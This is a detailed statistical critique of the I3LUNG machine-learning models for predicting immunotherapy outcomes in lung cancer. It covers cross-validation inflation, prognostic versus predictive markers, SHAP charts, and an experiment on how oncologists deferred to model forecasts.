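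Adding scans, slides or gene tests did not improve intermediate fusion for any outcome or patient group, even in cross-validation. Two alternatives did no better. The first, late fusion, trains a separate model on each source and combines their predictions at the end. The second is the design from *A Contrastive Variational AutoEncoder for NSCLC Survival Prediction with Missing Modalities*. Like intermediate fusion, it has an encoder for each source and a reconstruction loss, but it adds a third loss that pulls together the vectors of different sources from the same patient. Its developers had tested it on two public sets of 475 and 446 lung cancer patients, where it handled missing data better than two earlier models.

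The TITAN results are harder to interpret because the article describes them in two ways. According to the results section, TITAN gave similar results to Prov-GigaPath in multimodal models, but according to the methods section, models with TITAN features were not significantly better than the clinical-and-blood model for any outcome. If the second statement refers to early fusion in cross-validation, the gains in the table depended on the choice of slide model, which would make them less credible.

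The Milan group had found something similar earlier, when Provenzano and colleagues added radiomic features to 16 clinical variables in patients from the Milan institute. For 6-month survival, this raised the cross-validation AUC from 0.84 to 0.90, but the two models did not differ significantly in a test set of 49 patients (p = 0.91). For 24-month survival, the combined model reached an AUC of 0.79 in a test set of 41 patients, which was also not significantly better than clinical data alone (p = 0.14).

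### Why cross-validation can flatter a model

The highest scores came from small groups of patients. Across all sets, including the test and external ones, 400 patients had clinical data, a scan and a slide. For 24-month survival in patients on their first treatment, the width of the confidence intervals suggests that cross-validation used roughly 100 to 150 people. The hospitals were also unevenly represented. Milan supplied 364 of the 709 slides that the article attributes to individual training hospitals, so leaving Milan out for testing removed about half of those slides from training.

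The researchers also had many models to choose from. Slides, gene flags and either of the two sets of CT features can be added to the nine variables in 11 combinations. With three yes-or-no outcomes and 13 groups of patients, this makes 429 possible comparisons, not counting models for single hospitals. The researchers may not have run all of them, but they ran many, again without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the added data made no difference, about 21 of 429 comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level by chance.

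Picking the best of several models also inflates its score. Suppose 11 models all have a true AUC of 0.70, and chance typically moves each one's measured score by 0.05 in either direction. If these errors were independent, the best of the 11 would score about 0.78 on average. Models tested on the same patients tend to have similar errors, so the actual inflation would be smaller.

Multiple comparisons alone probably don't explain the largest gains. The p-value for 0.88 against 0.68 was 0.0001 or less, which would remain significant after a strict correction for 429 tests. But such a p-value assumes that the researchers fixed both models before scoring them, and in I3LUNG they had already used the same cross-validation scores to tune and choose the models. This was also true of the matched clinical-and-blood models, but those had only nine inputs, so there was much less to tune and far fewer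 ways to fit chance patterns than in a model with thousands of candidate features.

The timing of feature selection could matter even more. According to the article, the researchers used LASSO to select CT foundation-model features before training the models. This was fine if they reran LASSO each time they left a hospital out. But if they ran it once on all the training patients, the choice of features already reflected the outcomes of patients later used to test the model. Among 4,000 features of pure noise, about 200 would be significantly linked to survival by chance. Features selected for such links in all the patients would appear to work in the left-out hospital too, then fail in new patients. The extracted features are public, so other researchers could repeat the selection within each round and check whether the gains remain.

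The matched baselines were also weak. The main clinical-and-blood model had an AUC of 0.74 for 24-month survival in the test set, but the matched models in the table scored 0.60, 0.68 and 0.54. They probably had too few patients to learn from, and patients with complete data may also be harder to rank. The model with images that scored 0.91 was therefore compared with one that, at 0.54, was barely better than guessing. A hospital could instead use the main model, which was trained on all 1,550 patients, so a more useful test would be whether a multimodal model beats that one in the same people.

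The gains are also suspiciously large given how well images predict outcomes alone. To raise the AUC from 0.68 to 0.88, the images would need an AUC of about 0.86 by themselves. This estimate assumes that the images and the nine variables provide independent information, and that the scores of survivors and non-survivors follow bell curves of equal width. In the outside groups that Pai and colleagues tested, CT features alone reached about 0.64. Under the same assumptions, adding two independent sources of that strength would raise 0.68 to only about 0.75. Those patients had different treatments, and images might work better for immunotherapy, but a gain of 0.20 would still be surprising.

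### Too little data, or too little to add

Prelaj and colleagues attribute the lack of reliable gains to the data rather than the model architecture, because three different fusion designs gave similar results. Few patients had every type of data, and neural networks need many examples to learn, for instance, how a pattern on a slide changes the meaning of a blood test. The scans and slides also came from different machines and laboratories over a decade.

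The study may well have missed a real benefit from the added data. If patients with all three sources were spread evenly, only about 53 of the 400 would be in the test set, and fewer still in the analysis of 24-month survival. With 53 patients, an AUC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.14, so a real gain of 0.05 would probably go unnoticed. A benefit could also be hard to see with intermediate fusion, because its scores cover many patients who had no scan or slide. Even a large improvement in the minority with images would raise the overall AUC only slightly.

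However, the similar results could equally mean that scans and slides add little to the nine variables. For example, a large tumour on a CT scan often goes with high LDH and a poor performance status, which the model already includes. A small test set can easily miss a gain of 0.05, but it should usually have shown a gain of 0.20. Images may still help modestly, but the study gives little reason to expect a benefit as large as those in the table.

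More patients with complete data would help settle this. Researchers could train multimodal models on, say, 200, 400 and 800 such patients and test each model on the same held-out group. If a shortage of data is the problem, their lead over a clinical-and-blood model should grow as the number of training patients increases.

### How the university announced the result

UChicago Medicine reported an AUC of 0.77 for a model using clinical and blood data, and 0.88 for one that also used imaging and pathology. The announcement says that AUCs between 0.8 and 0.9 are considered "excellent". The two scores come from different kinds of test, so neither the 0.11 difference nor the move into the "excellent" range can be attributed to scans and slides alone.

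| | AUC of 0.77 | AUC of 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Data used | Clinical and blood | Clinical, blood, CT and slides |
| Patients | Test set, on first treatment for metastatic disease | Training set, on first treatment for metastatic disease, with complete data |
| Type of test | Patients kept out of training and tuning | Cross-validation, which also guided tuning and model choice |

The 0.88 should be compared with the matched clinical-and-blood model's 0.68, which also comes from cross-validation. That makes the gain look larger, at 0.20, but the researchers could not consistently reproduce it. In the article's abstract, they describe the benefit as "uncertain, not translated in TEST and EXVAL" (the test and external sets). The announcement leaves this out. The 0.77 should be compared with a multimodal model's AUC in the test set, but the article's main text gives no such figure for early fusion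 and refers readers to the supplementary files.

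## Comparison with patients who did not receive immunotherapy

All the scores so far come from patients who had immunotherapy, so they measure only how well a model predicts outcomes on that treatment. A doctor choosing a treatment also needs to know what would happen on the alternative. Prelaj and colleagues looked for evidence on this by applying the clinical-and-blood models to four groups of patients who had received other drugs.

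### Two scores with the same AUC

A prognostic marker indicates how patients will fare on any treatment, while a predictive marker indicates which patients will benefit more from a particular treatment. *Prognostic Biomarkers of Systemic Inflammation in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* gives EGFR mutations as a clear example of a predictive marker, because they indicate who will respond to drugs that target EGFR.

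The two are easy to confuse when everyone in a study had the same treatment. The tables use invented figures for two scores to show the share of patients alive after two years.

| Score A | Immunotherapy | Chemotherapy | Gain from immunotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Low | 30% | 15% | 15 points |

| Score B | Immunotherapy | Chemotherapy | Gain from immunotherapy |
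|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Low | 30% | 45% | −15 points |

Patients with a high score A live longer on either treatment, and immunotherapy raises the survival rate by 15 percentage points whatever the score. A doctor could use score A to tell patients what to expect, but would still give all of them immunotherapy. With score B, patients with a low score do better on chemotherapy, so a doctor should use the score to choose between the treatments.

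If half of the patients have a high score, both scores have an AUC of 0.70 among patients on immunotherapy. Their AUCs differ only among patients on chemotherapy, where score A has 0.72 and score B has 0.47. So a model that forecasts well for patients on immunotherapy but badly for those on other treatments might be predictive. This comparison works only if the treatment groups are otherwise alike.

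### Four groups on other treatments

Two of the groups, 132 patients in Milan and 139 in Chicago, had tumours with EGFR mutations and took tyrosine kinase inhibitors, drugs that block the EGFR protein. Another 91 patients in Milan had stage III cancer and received chemotherapy before surgery. The last 208, also from Milan, had chemotherapy as their first treatment and immunotherapy later. They belong to cohort C3 of the main study, but here the researchers used their data from the start of chemotherapy.

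For the 208 patients, the researchers used the model trained only on patients who had immunotherapy as their first treatment. The main model's training data included C3 patients from Milan, so this choice also kept the test separate from the training data.

| Group | Outcome | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EGFR-mutant, Milan (132) | Objective response | 0.57 ± 0.10 |
| EGFR-mutant, Chicago (139) | Objective response | 0.50 ± 0.13 |
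| Stage III, chemotherapy before surgery (91) | Objective response | 0.58 ± 0.12 |
| First-line chemotherapy, immunotherapy later (208) | Objective response | 0.58 |
| | Disease control | 0.58 |
| | Alive at 6 months | 0.72 ± 0.09 |
| | Alive at 24 months | 0.64 ± 0.08 |

In the 208 patients who did not receive immunotherapy, the models' predictions of response were close to chance. The AUC for survival at 6 months was similar to the main model's 0.69 in the immunotherapy test set, but at 24 months it was lower, at 0.64 compared with 0.74.

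The model ranked patients best and most consistently in the immunotherapy test set, especially for response, which Prelaj and colleagues think may reflect the drug's benefit more objectively. They suggest that the models may capture patterns specific to immunotherapy and not only general prognosis, though they call the comparisons preliminary. They also think the survival forecasts may have remained predictive in the 208 patients because these patients later received immunotherapy.

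### Other explanations for the drop

The Chicago results are a problem for this interpretation. All 251 patients in that external set had immunotherapy, but the simpler model's AUC for disease control was 0.55. That is as poor as the AUCs for response in the groups on other treatments, so an AUC near 0.5 doesn't show that the model predicted poorly because of the treatment.

Three of the comparison groups come from Milan, which also supplied training data, so the models' low scores on them can't be due to an unfamiliar hospital. But these patients differed from the training patients in ways that make ranking harder. Stage III cancer has by definition not spread to distant organs, so the inputs for bone, liver and brain metastases are the same for all 91 stage III patients. That leaves the model with six useful variables. Patients also have to be fairly fit to have surgery, so performance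 status probably varies little among surgical patients.

Patients in the EGFR groups have a different disease. Many people with these mutations have never smoked, and the targeted drugs shrink most of their tumours. If a drug shrank tumours in 80% of patients regardless of their score, the score's AUC for response would be 0.5, but that would not be evidence for or against using the score to guide immunotherapy in other patients.

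The outcomes differ too. In three of the groups, the reported AUC is for objective response, while the 0.71 from the immunotherapy test set is for disease control. Only the group of 208 patients has an AUC for disease control, and it comes from a different model. The groups are also small. In the stage III group, the confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so the model could have done no better than chance or nearly as well as in the test set.

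The 208 are an unusual group of chemotherapy patients because they all lived long enough to receive immunotherapy afterwards. The group excludes anyone who died during chemotherapy or became too ill for a second treatment, as well as patients whose cancer stayed under control for so long that they never needed one. Excluding both extremes makes the remaining patients more alike, which tends to lower the AUC.

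Ordinary prognosis explains the survival results in the 208 patients better than a delayed effect of immunotherapy does. If the forecasts worked because of later immunotherapy, they should have worked better at 24 months than at 6, when many patients would have had little or no immunotherapy. Instead, they worked better at 6 months, although the margins of error are wide. This reasoning holds only if the researchers counted survival from the start of chemotherapy, which the article does not state for this group. If they counted from the start of immunotherapy, the result provides little evidence about survival on chemotherapy.

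Most of the model's inputs are also known prognostic factors. Prelaj and colleagues analysed which inputs drove the 24-month forecasts and found that performance status above 0 and metastases in bone, liver and brain had strong negative effects. They describe these as prognostic factors and say that clinical and blood data seem to capture "much of the prognostic signal".

### The precedent of LIPI

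Researchers once drew a similar conclusion about LIPI, the index based on white blood cells and LDH. In its original 2018 study, LIPI was linked to survival on immunotherapy but not in a comparison group on chemotherapy. Three of its developers recall in *Comment on Hopkins et al. Value of the Lung Immune Prognostic Index* (Auclin, Mezquita and Besse, 2021) that this suggested LIPI might be predictive.

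Larger data sets did not confirm this. Kazandjian and colleagues found in data from prospective trials that LIPI was prognostic for patients on immunotherapy, chemotherapy and targeted drugs, though it seemed to separate patients best on immunotherapy. *Prognostic models for immunotherapy in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a pooled analysis by Sorich and colleagues that linked LIPI to both survival and tumour response in patients on docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug. The I3LUNG model uses LDH and a ratio much like LIPI's, and its comparison groups are also small, so larger groups could overturn its result too.

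LIPI may still be partly predictive. In the IMpower150 trial, patients with the worst LIPI score seemed to gain nothing from adding atezolizumab to chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug that blocks the growth of blood vessels. But only 121 patients had that score, and the difference in survival benefit between the LIPI groups was not significant (p = 0.66). *Value of the Lung Immune Prognostic Index*, which reported the analysis, calls the evidence insufficient.

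### Testing for an interaction

To show that a marker is predictive, researchers need a randomised trial in which one group did not get immunotherapy. They must measure the marker in both groups and test whether the treatment's effect depends on it, as *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma* explains. Assigning treatment by chance should make the two groups alike on average in stage, fitness and everything else.

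For survival, the test adds a term to the Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁T + b₂S + b₃TS)

T is 1 for patients assigned to immunotherapy and 0 for those assigned to chemotherapy, and S is the model's score. The coefficient b₂ measures how strongly the score is linked to survival on chemotherapy, which is its prognostic value. The hazard ratio, meaning the hazard on immunotherapy divided by the hazard on chemotherapy, is:

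hazard ratio = e^(b₁ + b₃S)

If b₃ is zero, immunotherapy changes the hazard by the same factor for everyone. Suppose b₁ is −0.1, b₃ is −0.5, and S is 0 for a low score and 1 for a high one. Immunotherapy then multiplies the hazard by e^(−0.1), or 0.90, in patients with a low score and by e^(−0.6), or 0.55, in those with a high score. The interaction test checks whether b₃ differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

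Researchers often skip this step and report that a marker is significant on one treatment but not the other. *Genomic biomarkers of immunotherapy plus chemotherapy in patients with advanced NSCLC* tests a genetic score this way in 699 patients from the OAK trial, which randomly assigned people with previously treated lung cancer to atezolizumab or docetaxel. A one-unit rise in the score multiplied the hazard of death by 0.86 (0.76–0.98) on atezolizumab and by 0.93 (0.82–1.05) on docetaxel. Only the atezolizumab figure is significant, and the paper treats the score as specific to immunotherapy. But the two figures are close, and a rough calculation from their confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.4 for the difference.

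Interactions are hard to detect. If researchers split a trial into two equal halves by score, each half gives a less precise estimate of the treatment's effect than the whole trial does. The difference between the two estimates is less precise still, with a standard error twice that of the overall effect. A trial would therefore need about four times as many patients to detect an interaction as large as the treatment effect it was designed to find.

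### What randomised trials have found

Li, Shahnam and colleagues (2026) published the closest test of the I3LUNG question in *Heterogeneous treatment effect of immune checkpoint inhibitors by pretreatment prognosis*. They used individual records of 7,053 patients from ten randomised trials of atezolizumab in several cancers. For each trial, they trained a machine-learning model to predict survival from patients' characteristics before treatment, without using data on which treatment each patient received. They then tested whether atezolizumab's effect varied with the prediction, first across three risk groups and then using the continuous score.

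Five of the trials, with 3,868 patients, were in NSCLC.

| Trial | Patients | p-value, risk groups | p-value, continuous score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAK | 1,225 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| IMpower130 | 686 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| IMpower131 | 683 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| IMpower132 | 578 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| IMpower150 | 696 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Only one of these ten p-values is below 0.05, and pooling the lung trials gave p-values of 0.16 and 0.36. Across all ten trials, the models had a median C-index of 0.66, the same as the I3LUNG Cox model in its test set. LDH and NLR were often among the ten-trial models' most important inputs. So a score can predict survival about as well as the I3LUNG model without giving clear evidence of which patients benefit more from immunotherapy.

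The effect of atezolizumab did seem to depend on prognosis in IMvigor211, a bladder cancer trial. The hazard ratio for death with atezolizumab, compared with chemotherapy, was 0.62 in patients with the best prognosis and 1.22 in those with the worst. Li and colleagues have no clear biological explanation for this difference and want other trials to confirm it.

Their lung results don't rule out an interaction in I3LUNG. The trials mostly enrolled fairly fit patients, which makes differences by prognosis harder to see, and even a few thousand patients can be too few to detect an interaction. The I3LUNG model was also trained only on patients who received immunotherapy, so its weights could reflect something specific to the drug that a general survival model would miss. Still, with inputs this similar, the model seems more likely to be mainly prognostic.

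A prognostic score can still help doctors and patients judge how large a benefit to expect, because the same relative effect can produce different absolute gains. If immunotherapy multiplies everyone's hazard of death by 0.7, a patient with a 40% chance of living two years on chemotherapy has a 53% chance on immunotherapy, a gain of 13 percentage points. A patient with a 5% chance on chemotherapy has about a 12% chance on immunotherapy, a gain of 7 points.

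Blood-based tumour mutational burden (the number of mutations in tumour DNA found in the blood) shows why researchers have to look at patients both above and below a cut-off. Earlier analyses had mostly examined patients with high values. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) reanalysed OAK and POPLAR, a smaller trial of the same two drugs, in *Reassessment of bTMB as a Predictive Biomarker in NSCLC Immunotherapy*. The table gives the hazard ratio for atezolizumab against docetaxel, using a cut-off of 14 mutations per million letters of DNA. Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies.

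| Trial | Outcome | High burden | Low burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPLAR (211 patients) | Progression-free survival | 0.50 | 1.23 |
| POPLAR | Overall survival | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| OAK (583 patients) | Progression-free survival | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| OAK | Overall survival | 0.63 | 0.63 |

In OAK, atezolizumab cut the hazard of death by 37% in both patients with a high burden and those with a low burden, so this result is not a reason to measure the burden. Liu and colleagues conclude that the marker is predictive for progression-free survival but not clearly for overall survival. They treat even the progression result as exploratory, because they planned the analysis after the trials were done and because the overall survival findings were inconclusive. They also tried 12 cut-offs without correcting for the number of comparisons.

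The standard is strict, and researchers still disagree about whether PD-L1 meets it. *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* reports that patients with PD-L1 on their tumours also live longer on chemotherapy. The review describes PD-L1's predictive value in advanced NSCLC as unproven, because large trials have rarely shown that the hazard ratio differs significantly between PD-L1 levels.

Researchers could test the I3LUNG model in the same way using existing trials. Li and colleagues obtained their records through Vivli, a platform for sharing trial data, and most of the model's nine inputs are routine measurements. Researchers would calculate each patient's score without retraining the model, then test whether the score interacts with treatment. They would have to consider that many patients assigned to chemotherapy may have received immunotherapy later, which can hide a difference in survival.

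A trial comparing immunotherapy with chemotherapy would not show which patients need both. Prelaj and colleagues suggest that their model may help find patients with high PD-L1 who could skip chemotherapy. Supporting this would require an interaction test in a trial that randomly assigned patients to immunotherapy alone or to the combination. Their other suggested use, finding patients likely to die within six months, requires only an accurate forecast, but doctors would still need evidence that a different approach helps these patients.

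### Models built to compare treatments

Some researchers train models to estimate the effect of a treatment directly. For adding chemotherapy to immunotherapy, the quantity of interest for a patient with characteristics x is:

benefit(x) = risk of progression on immunotherapy alone − risk of progression on the combination

If a patient's estimated risk of progression within three months is 45% on immunotherapy alone and 30% on the combination, the estimated benefit of the combination is 15 percentage points. Each patient receives only one of the treatments, so the model has to estimate the risk on the other from similar patients.

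Saad, Al-Tashi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-learning driven strategies for adapting immunotherapy in metastatic NSCLC*, built such a model, called A-STEP, from 28 genetic and 6 clinical features. They used data on 2,300 patients from four cohorts, including 750 from the MD Anderson Cancer Center and 1,077 from Dana-Farber. For more than half of the patients, A-STEP recommended a different treatment from the one they had received, most often a switch to the combination. PD-L1 and the genes FBXW7 and APC were among the features that mattered most.

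In an external cohort, Saad and colleagues compared patients whose treatment had matched A-STEP's recommendation with those whose treatment had not. Over two years, the hazard ratio for progression or death in matched versus unmatched patients was 0.60 among those on immunotherapy alone and 0.58 among those on the combination. If treatment choice alone explained these ratios, following the model would greatly benefit patients.

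But the patients came from ordinary care, where doctors chose the treatments. Suppose some patients had immunotherapy alone because they were too frail for chemotherapy. A-STEP usually favours combining the two, so many of these patients would count as treated against its advice, and their poor outcomes would make the advice look better than it is. Six clinical features are unlikely to capture everything that influenced the doctors' choices. MD Anderson's *Machine learning model improves treatment selection in non-small cell lung cancer* (2025) also says that this use needs continued validation.

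Even so, A-STEP addresses the choice between immunotherapy alone and the combination more directly than the I3LUNG model, which has no input for treatment.

Training on randomised trials avoids the bias that arises when doctors choose who gets which treatment. Arango-Argoty, Bikiel and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Predictive Biomarker Discovery with Contrastive Learning to Improve Clinical Trial Outcomes*, trained a neural network to identify patients who live longer on immunotherapy than similar patients do on other treatments, then simplified the result into a decision tree. Using only early study data, they found a marker that could have guided enrolment in OAK. Patients with the marker had a 15% improvement in survival risk compared with the original trial. The analysis was retrospective, and AstraZeneca, which sells the checkpoint inhibitor durvalumab, funded it.

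*Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy*, a review, describes I-SABR-SELECT, a model that uses data from a randomised trial in early-stage lung cancer. It combines clinical data with CT features to estimate how much a patient would gain from adding immunotherapy to precisely targeted radiotherapy. The gain was larger among patients for whom the model recommended adding immunotherapy. The trial's patients had small tumours treatable with radiation, so the result can't be applied to advanced disease.

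The same approach might eventually show whether scans contain predictive information. *Enhancing predictive imaging biomarker discovery through treatment effect analysis* (2024) proposes a way to check whether a network has learned image features that predict a treatment's effect or only features linked to prognosis. So far its developers have tested the method on real images with outcomes they simulated, so they already knew the correct answer.

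## The experiment with 20 physicians

Prelaj and colleagues also tested whether doctors forecast outcomes better with the clinical-and-blood model than without it. They recruited 20 oncologists from the project's hospitals in Milan, Barcelona, Grosshansdorf, Athens and Chicago. Ten were lung cancer experts, and the other ten were resident doctors or general oncologists.

The doctors assessed 100 real patients, 80 from the test set and 20 from Chicago. One expert and one non-expert assessed each patient, and each doctor had ten patients, for a total of 200 assessments. Nearly all the patients (96) were on their first treatment for metastatic disease, and half had chemotherapy as well as immunotherapy.

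### How the experiment worked

In the first phase, the doctors worked without the model. They saw the nine variables it uses, other relevant medical facts, and a CT image or tissue slide if the patient had one. Only 35 patients had a CT image and 42 had a slide. For each patient, the doctors predicted whether the treatment would control the disease. They also chose one of five survival ranges: under 6 months, 6–12, 12–18, 18–24, or at least 24 months.

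In the second phase, the doctors answered the same questions about the same patients with the help of model forecasts. They saw a forecast of disease control from logistic regression, a survival curve from a Cox model, and charts showing how each variable had affected the forecasts. The researchers provided video tutorials on reading the charts. The experiment did not use a multimodal model, so the doctors had more information about many patients than the models used.

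### How a SHAP chart works

The charts use SHAP, a method that splits one prediction into a contribution from each input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a reward among players who earned it together. For a linear model whose inputs are independent of one another, the contribution of input j is:

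contribution_j = b_j × (x_j − average of x_j)

Here b_j is the input's coefficient and x_j is the patient's value for that input. The prediction for this patient is the model's average prediction plus the sum of all the contributions.

The next table applies this to the invented patient from the earlier logistic regression example, a former smoker with bone metastases and a z of −0.1 for survival to 24 months. The coefficients are the same, and the averages are also invented. For yes-or-no inputs, the average is the share of patients with a "yes".

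| Input | Patient's value | Average | Coefficient | SHAP contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction (z) | | | | −0.22 |
| Male | 1 | 0.65 | −0.2 | −0.07 |
| Performance status 1 or worse | 1 | 0.65 | −0.6 | −0.21 |
| Current or former smoker | 1 | 0.90 | +0.3 | +0.03 |
| PD-L1 of 50% or more | 1 | 0.35 | +0.4 | +0.26 |
| Bone metastases | 1 | 0.30 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| Liver metastases | 0 | 0.20 | −0.7 | +0.14 |
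| Brain metastases | 0 | 0.20 | −0.3 | +0.06 |
| NLR | 4 | 5 | −0.1 | +0.10 |
| LDH above normal | 0 | 0.40 | −0.4 | +0.16 |
| **Patient's prediction (z)** | | | | **−0.10** |

A chart of these numbers would start at −0.22 and move left or right by each contribution until it reached −0.10. This changes the probability from about 0.45 to 0.48. The bone metastases count most against this patient, and the high PD-L1 most in his favour.

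SHAP compares a patient with the average patient. An NLR of 4 lowers z by 0.4 in the regression formula, but its SHAP contribution is positive because the average patient has an NLR of 5. Having no liver metastases also counts in the patient's favour.

In a random forest, the effect of one input can depend on another, so each input's contribution depends on the order in which one adds them. SHAP averages each input's contribution over every possible order. Suppose a model gives patients a 60% chance of surviving two years, or 20% if they have both high LDH and liver metastases. If half of patients have each problem, independently of the other, the average prediction is 50%. For a patient with both, adding high LDH first lowers the prediction to 40%, and adding liver metastases then lowers it to 20%. In the opposite order, liver metastases account for 10 points of the drop and high LDH for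 20, so each accounts for 15 points on average.

A SHAP chart shows how the model reached a forecast but not whether the forecast is right. If a doctor rates a fully active patient's performance status as 1 instead of 0, the chart will show performance status lowering the forecast but won't show that the rating is wrong. The chart also shows a contribution for an imputed LDH value, just as it does for a measured one.

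### Which variables mattered most

Prelaj and colleagues also combined SHAP values from many patients to see which inputs had the most influence overall. For 24-month survival, these were performance status, metastases in bone, liver and brain, and NLR. High LDH shifted the model's prediction towards disease progression.

Oncologists already use all of these to judge a patient's outlook. In UChicago Medicine's announcement, Garassino says that alignment between "machine and clinical logic" is essential for building trust. Some alignment was inevitable because Garassino and Prelaj had chosen the nine inputs using their clinical knowledge. The SHAP results are a useful check that the model didn't learn an absurd rule, such as treating liver metastases as a good sign, but they are weak evidence of its accuracy.

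### More responders recognised

With the model's help, the doctors recognised more of the patients whose disease the treatment controlled. The table gives their sensitivity.

| Doctors | Without the model | With the model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.0011 |
| Lung cancer experts | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.0201 |
| Non-experts | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.0209 |

Accuracy, the share of all answers that were correct, rose from 0.57 to 0.65 (p = 0.0431), a relative increase of about 13%. The researchers also describe this as a 37% increase in correct predictions, but that figure is an odds ratio of 1.37, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). The odds are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so they rise faster than the share of correct answers.

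The two p-values differ because the accuracy test pairs each doctor's two answers about a patient, while the regression behind the odds ratio treats them as unrelated. The paired test uses only the answers that changed between right and wrong. It suits this design better, but it still treats the 200 assessments as independent, although each doctor made ten of them and each patient appears in two. If a few doctors were easily swayed, the p-value of 0.0431 overstates how certain the result is.

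UChicago Medicine's announcement says that the tool improved sensitivity "from an AUC of 0.72 to 0.87", which confuses sensitivity with AUC. A doctor who called every patient a responder would have a sensitivity of 1.0 but an AUC of 0.5. The announcement also describes AUCs between 0.8 and 0.9 as "excellent", so readers could easily conclude that doctors using the tool reached that level.

### How many non-responders the doctors missed

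Prelaj and colleagues say that specificity, which was already low, fell slightly with the model. The article's table of patient characteristics lists 65 of the 100 patients as having disease control. Based on that number and the other reported figures, specificity would be about 0.29 without the model and 0.24 with it.

However, the non-experts' published sensitivity of 0.90 can't come from 65 patients, because 58 out of 65 is 0.89 and 59 out of 65 is 0.91. All the published sensitivities and their p-values fit 60 patients, so the next table uses 60. Apart from the sensitivities, the table's numbers are derived, not published.

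| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Responders correctly identified, of 120 | 87 | 104 |
| Non-responders correctly identified, of 80 | 27 | 25 |
| Correct answers, of 200 | 114 | 129 |
| Sensitivity | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Specificity | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Average of sensitivity and specificity | 0.53 | 0.59 |

By either calculation, the doctors missed at least two thirds of the patients whose cancer progressed, with or without the model. The average of their sensitivity and specificity, which is the same as the AUC for a yes-or-no answer, rose from about 0.53 without the model to about 0.59 with it. Guessing would give 0.5, so the unaided doctors did little better than chance.

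If 60 of the 100 patients had disease control, calling every patient a responder would be right 60% of the time. Doctors were right less often than that without the model and slightly more often with it. If the correct number is 65, this approach would be as accurate as the doctors were with the model.

The doctors also became more optimistic, labelling about 80% of patients as responders with the model and 70% without it. This explains only part of the improvement, because the model's forecasts also helped them tell responders from non-responders. They predicted progression in 60 assessments without the model and 41 with it. If they had changed 19 of those 60 answers at random, they would have corrected about 10 and made about 9 correct ones wrong. Instead, they recognised 17 more responders and only 2 fewer non-responders.

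The value of this trade-off depends on how doctors use the prediction. Prelaj and colleagues say that higher sensitivity means missing fewer patients who are likely to benefit from immunotherapy. This would matter if doctors were withholding immunotherapy from patients they expected to do badly. If doctors instead want to find patients who also need chemotherapy, or a trial of a new treatment, specificity matters more, and it did not improve.

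### Following right and wrong advice

To see how doctors used the advice, the researchers adopted a scheme from *Reply to* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024), a response to critics of an experiment on diagnosing melanoma. The scheme sorts each case by whether the doctor was right at first, whether the tool was right, and whether the doctor then changed the answer. It counts good outcomes as well as errors.

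When the model was right and the doctor was wrong, doctors switched to the model's answer 74.5% of the time. When the model was wrong and the doctor was right, experts switched 72.2% of the time and non-experts 63.6%. The percentages and p-values are consistent only with small numbers of cases. The table compares these counts, which are again derived for I3LUNG, with those from the melanoma experiment.

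| | I3LUNG: doctors who switched | Melanoma: doctors who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, tool right | 35 of 47 (74.5%) | 199 of 359 (55%) |
| Doctor right, tool wrong | 20 of 29 (69%) | 64 of 146 (44%) |

The I3LUNG doctors were almost as likely to follow the model's advice when it was wrong as when it was right. They disagreed with the model in 76 assessments and switched to its answer in 55 of them, or 72%. Switching in a random 72% of disagreements would have gained them about 34 right answers and lost them about 21. They actually gained 35 and lost 20. Almost all the improvement therefore came from deferring to a model that was right more often than they were, and hardly any came from judging when to trust it.

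The same counts imply that the model alone was right about 66 of the 100 patients. The doctors were right 64.5% of the time with its help, so combining the two was no more accurate than using the model alone. It is reasonable for doctors to defer to a model that predicts better than they do, but this would stop being useful at a hospital where the model predicts badly, as it did for disease control in Chicago. Only 20 of the 100 patients came from Chicago, too few to show whether the doctors noticed a difference.

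The evidence that experts followed wrong advice more often than non-experts is weak. The percentages correspond to 13 of 18 cases for experts and 7 of 11 for non-experts. If non-experts had followed the wrong advice in one more case, their percentage would have been higher than the experts'.

Experience helped radiologists resist wrong AI suggestions in a larger experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A skilled reader can use evidence in the mammogram to reject bad advice.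 Physicians forecasting response to immunotherapy may have much less evidence to use, since without the model the I3LUNG experts were no more accurate than the non-experts.

Doctors don't defer this much in every setting. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations despite reporting less trust in them. It contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists mostly relied on their own judgement. Dermatologists classify skin images every day, whereas an oncologist rarely has to make a yes-or-no forecast of disease control.

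### Agreement between experts and non-experts

Prelaj and colleagues measured how often the two doctors who judged each patient agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. For disease control, κ rose from 0.11 to 0.48, which the researchers class as a change from slight to moderate agreement.

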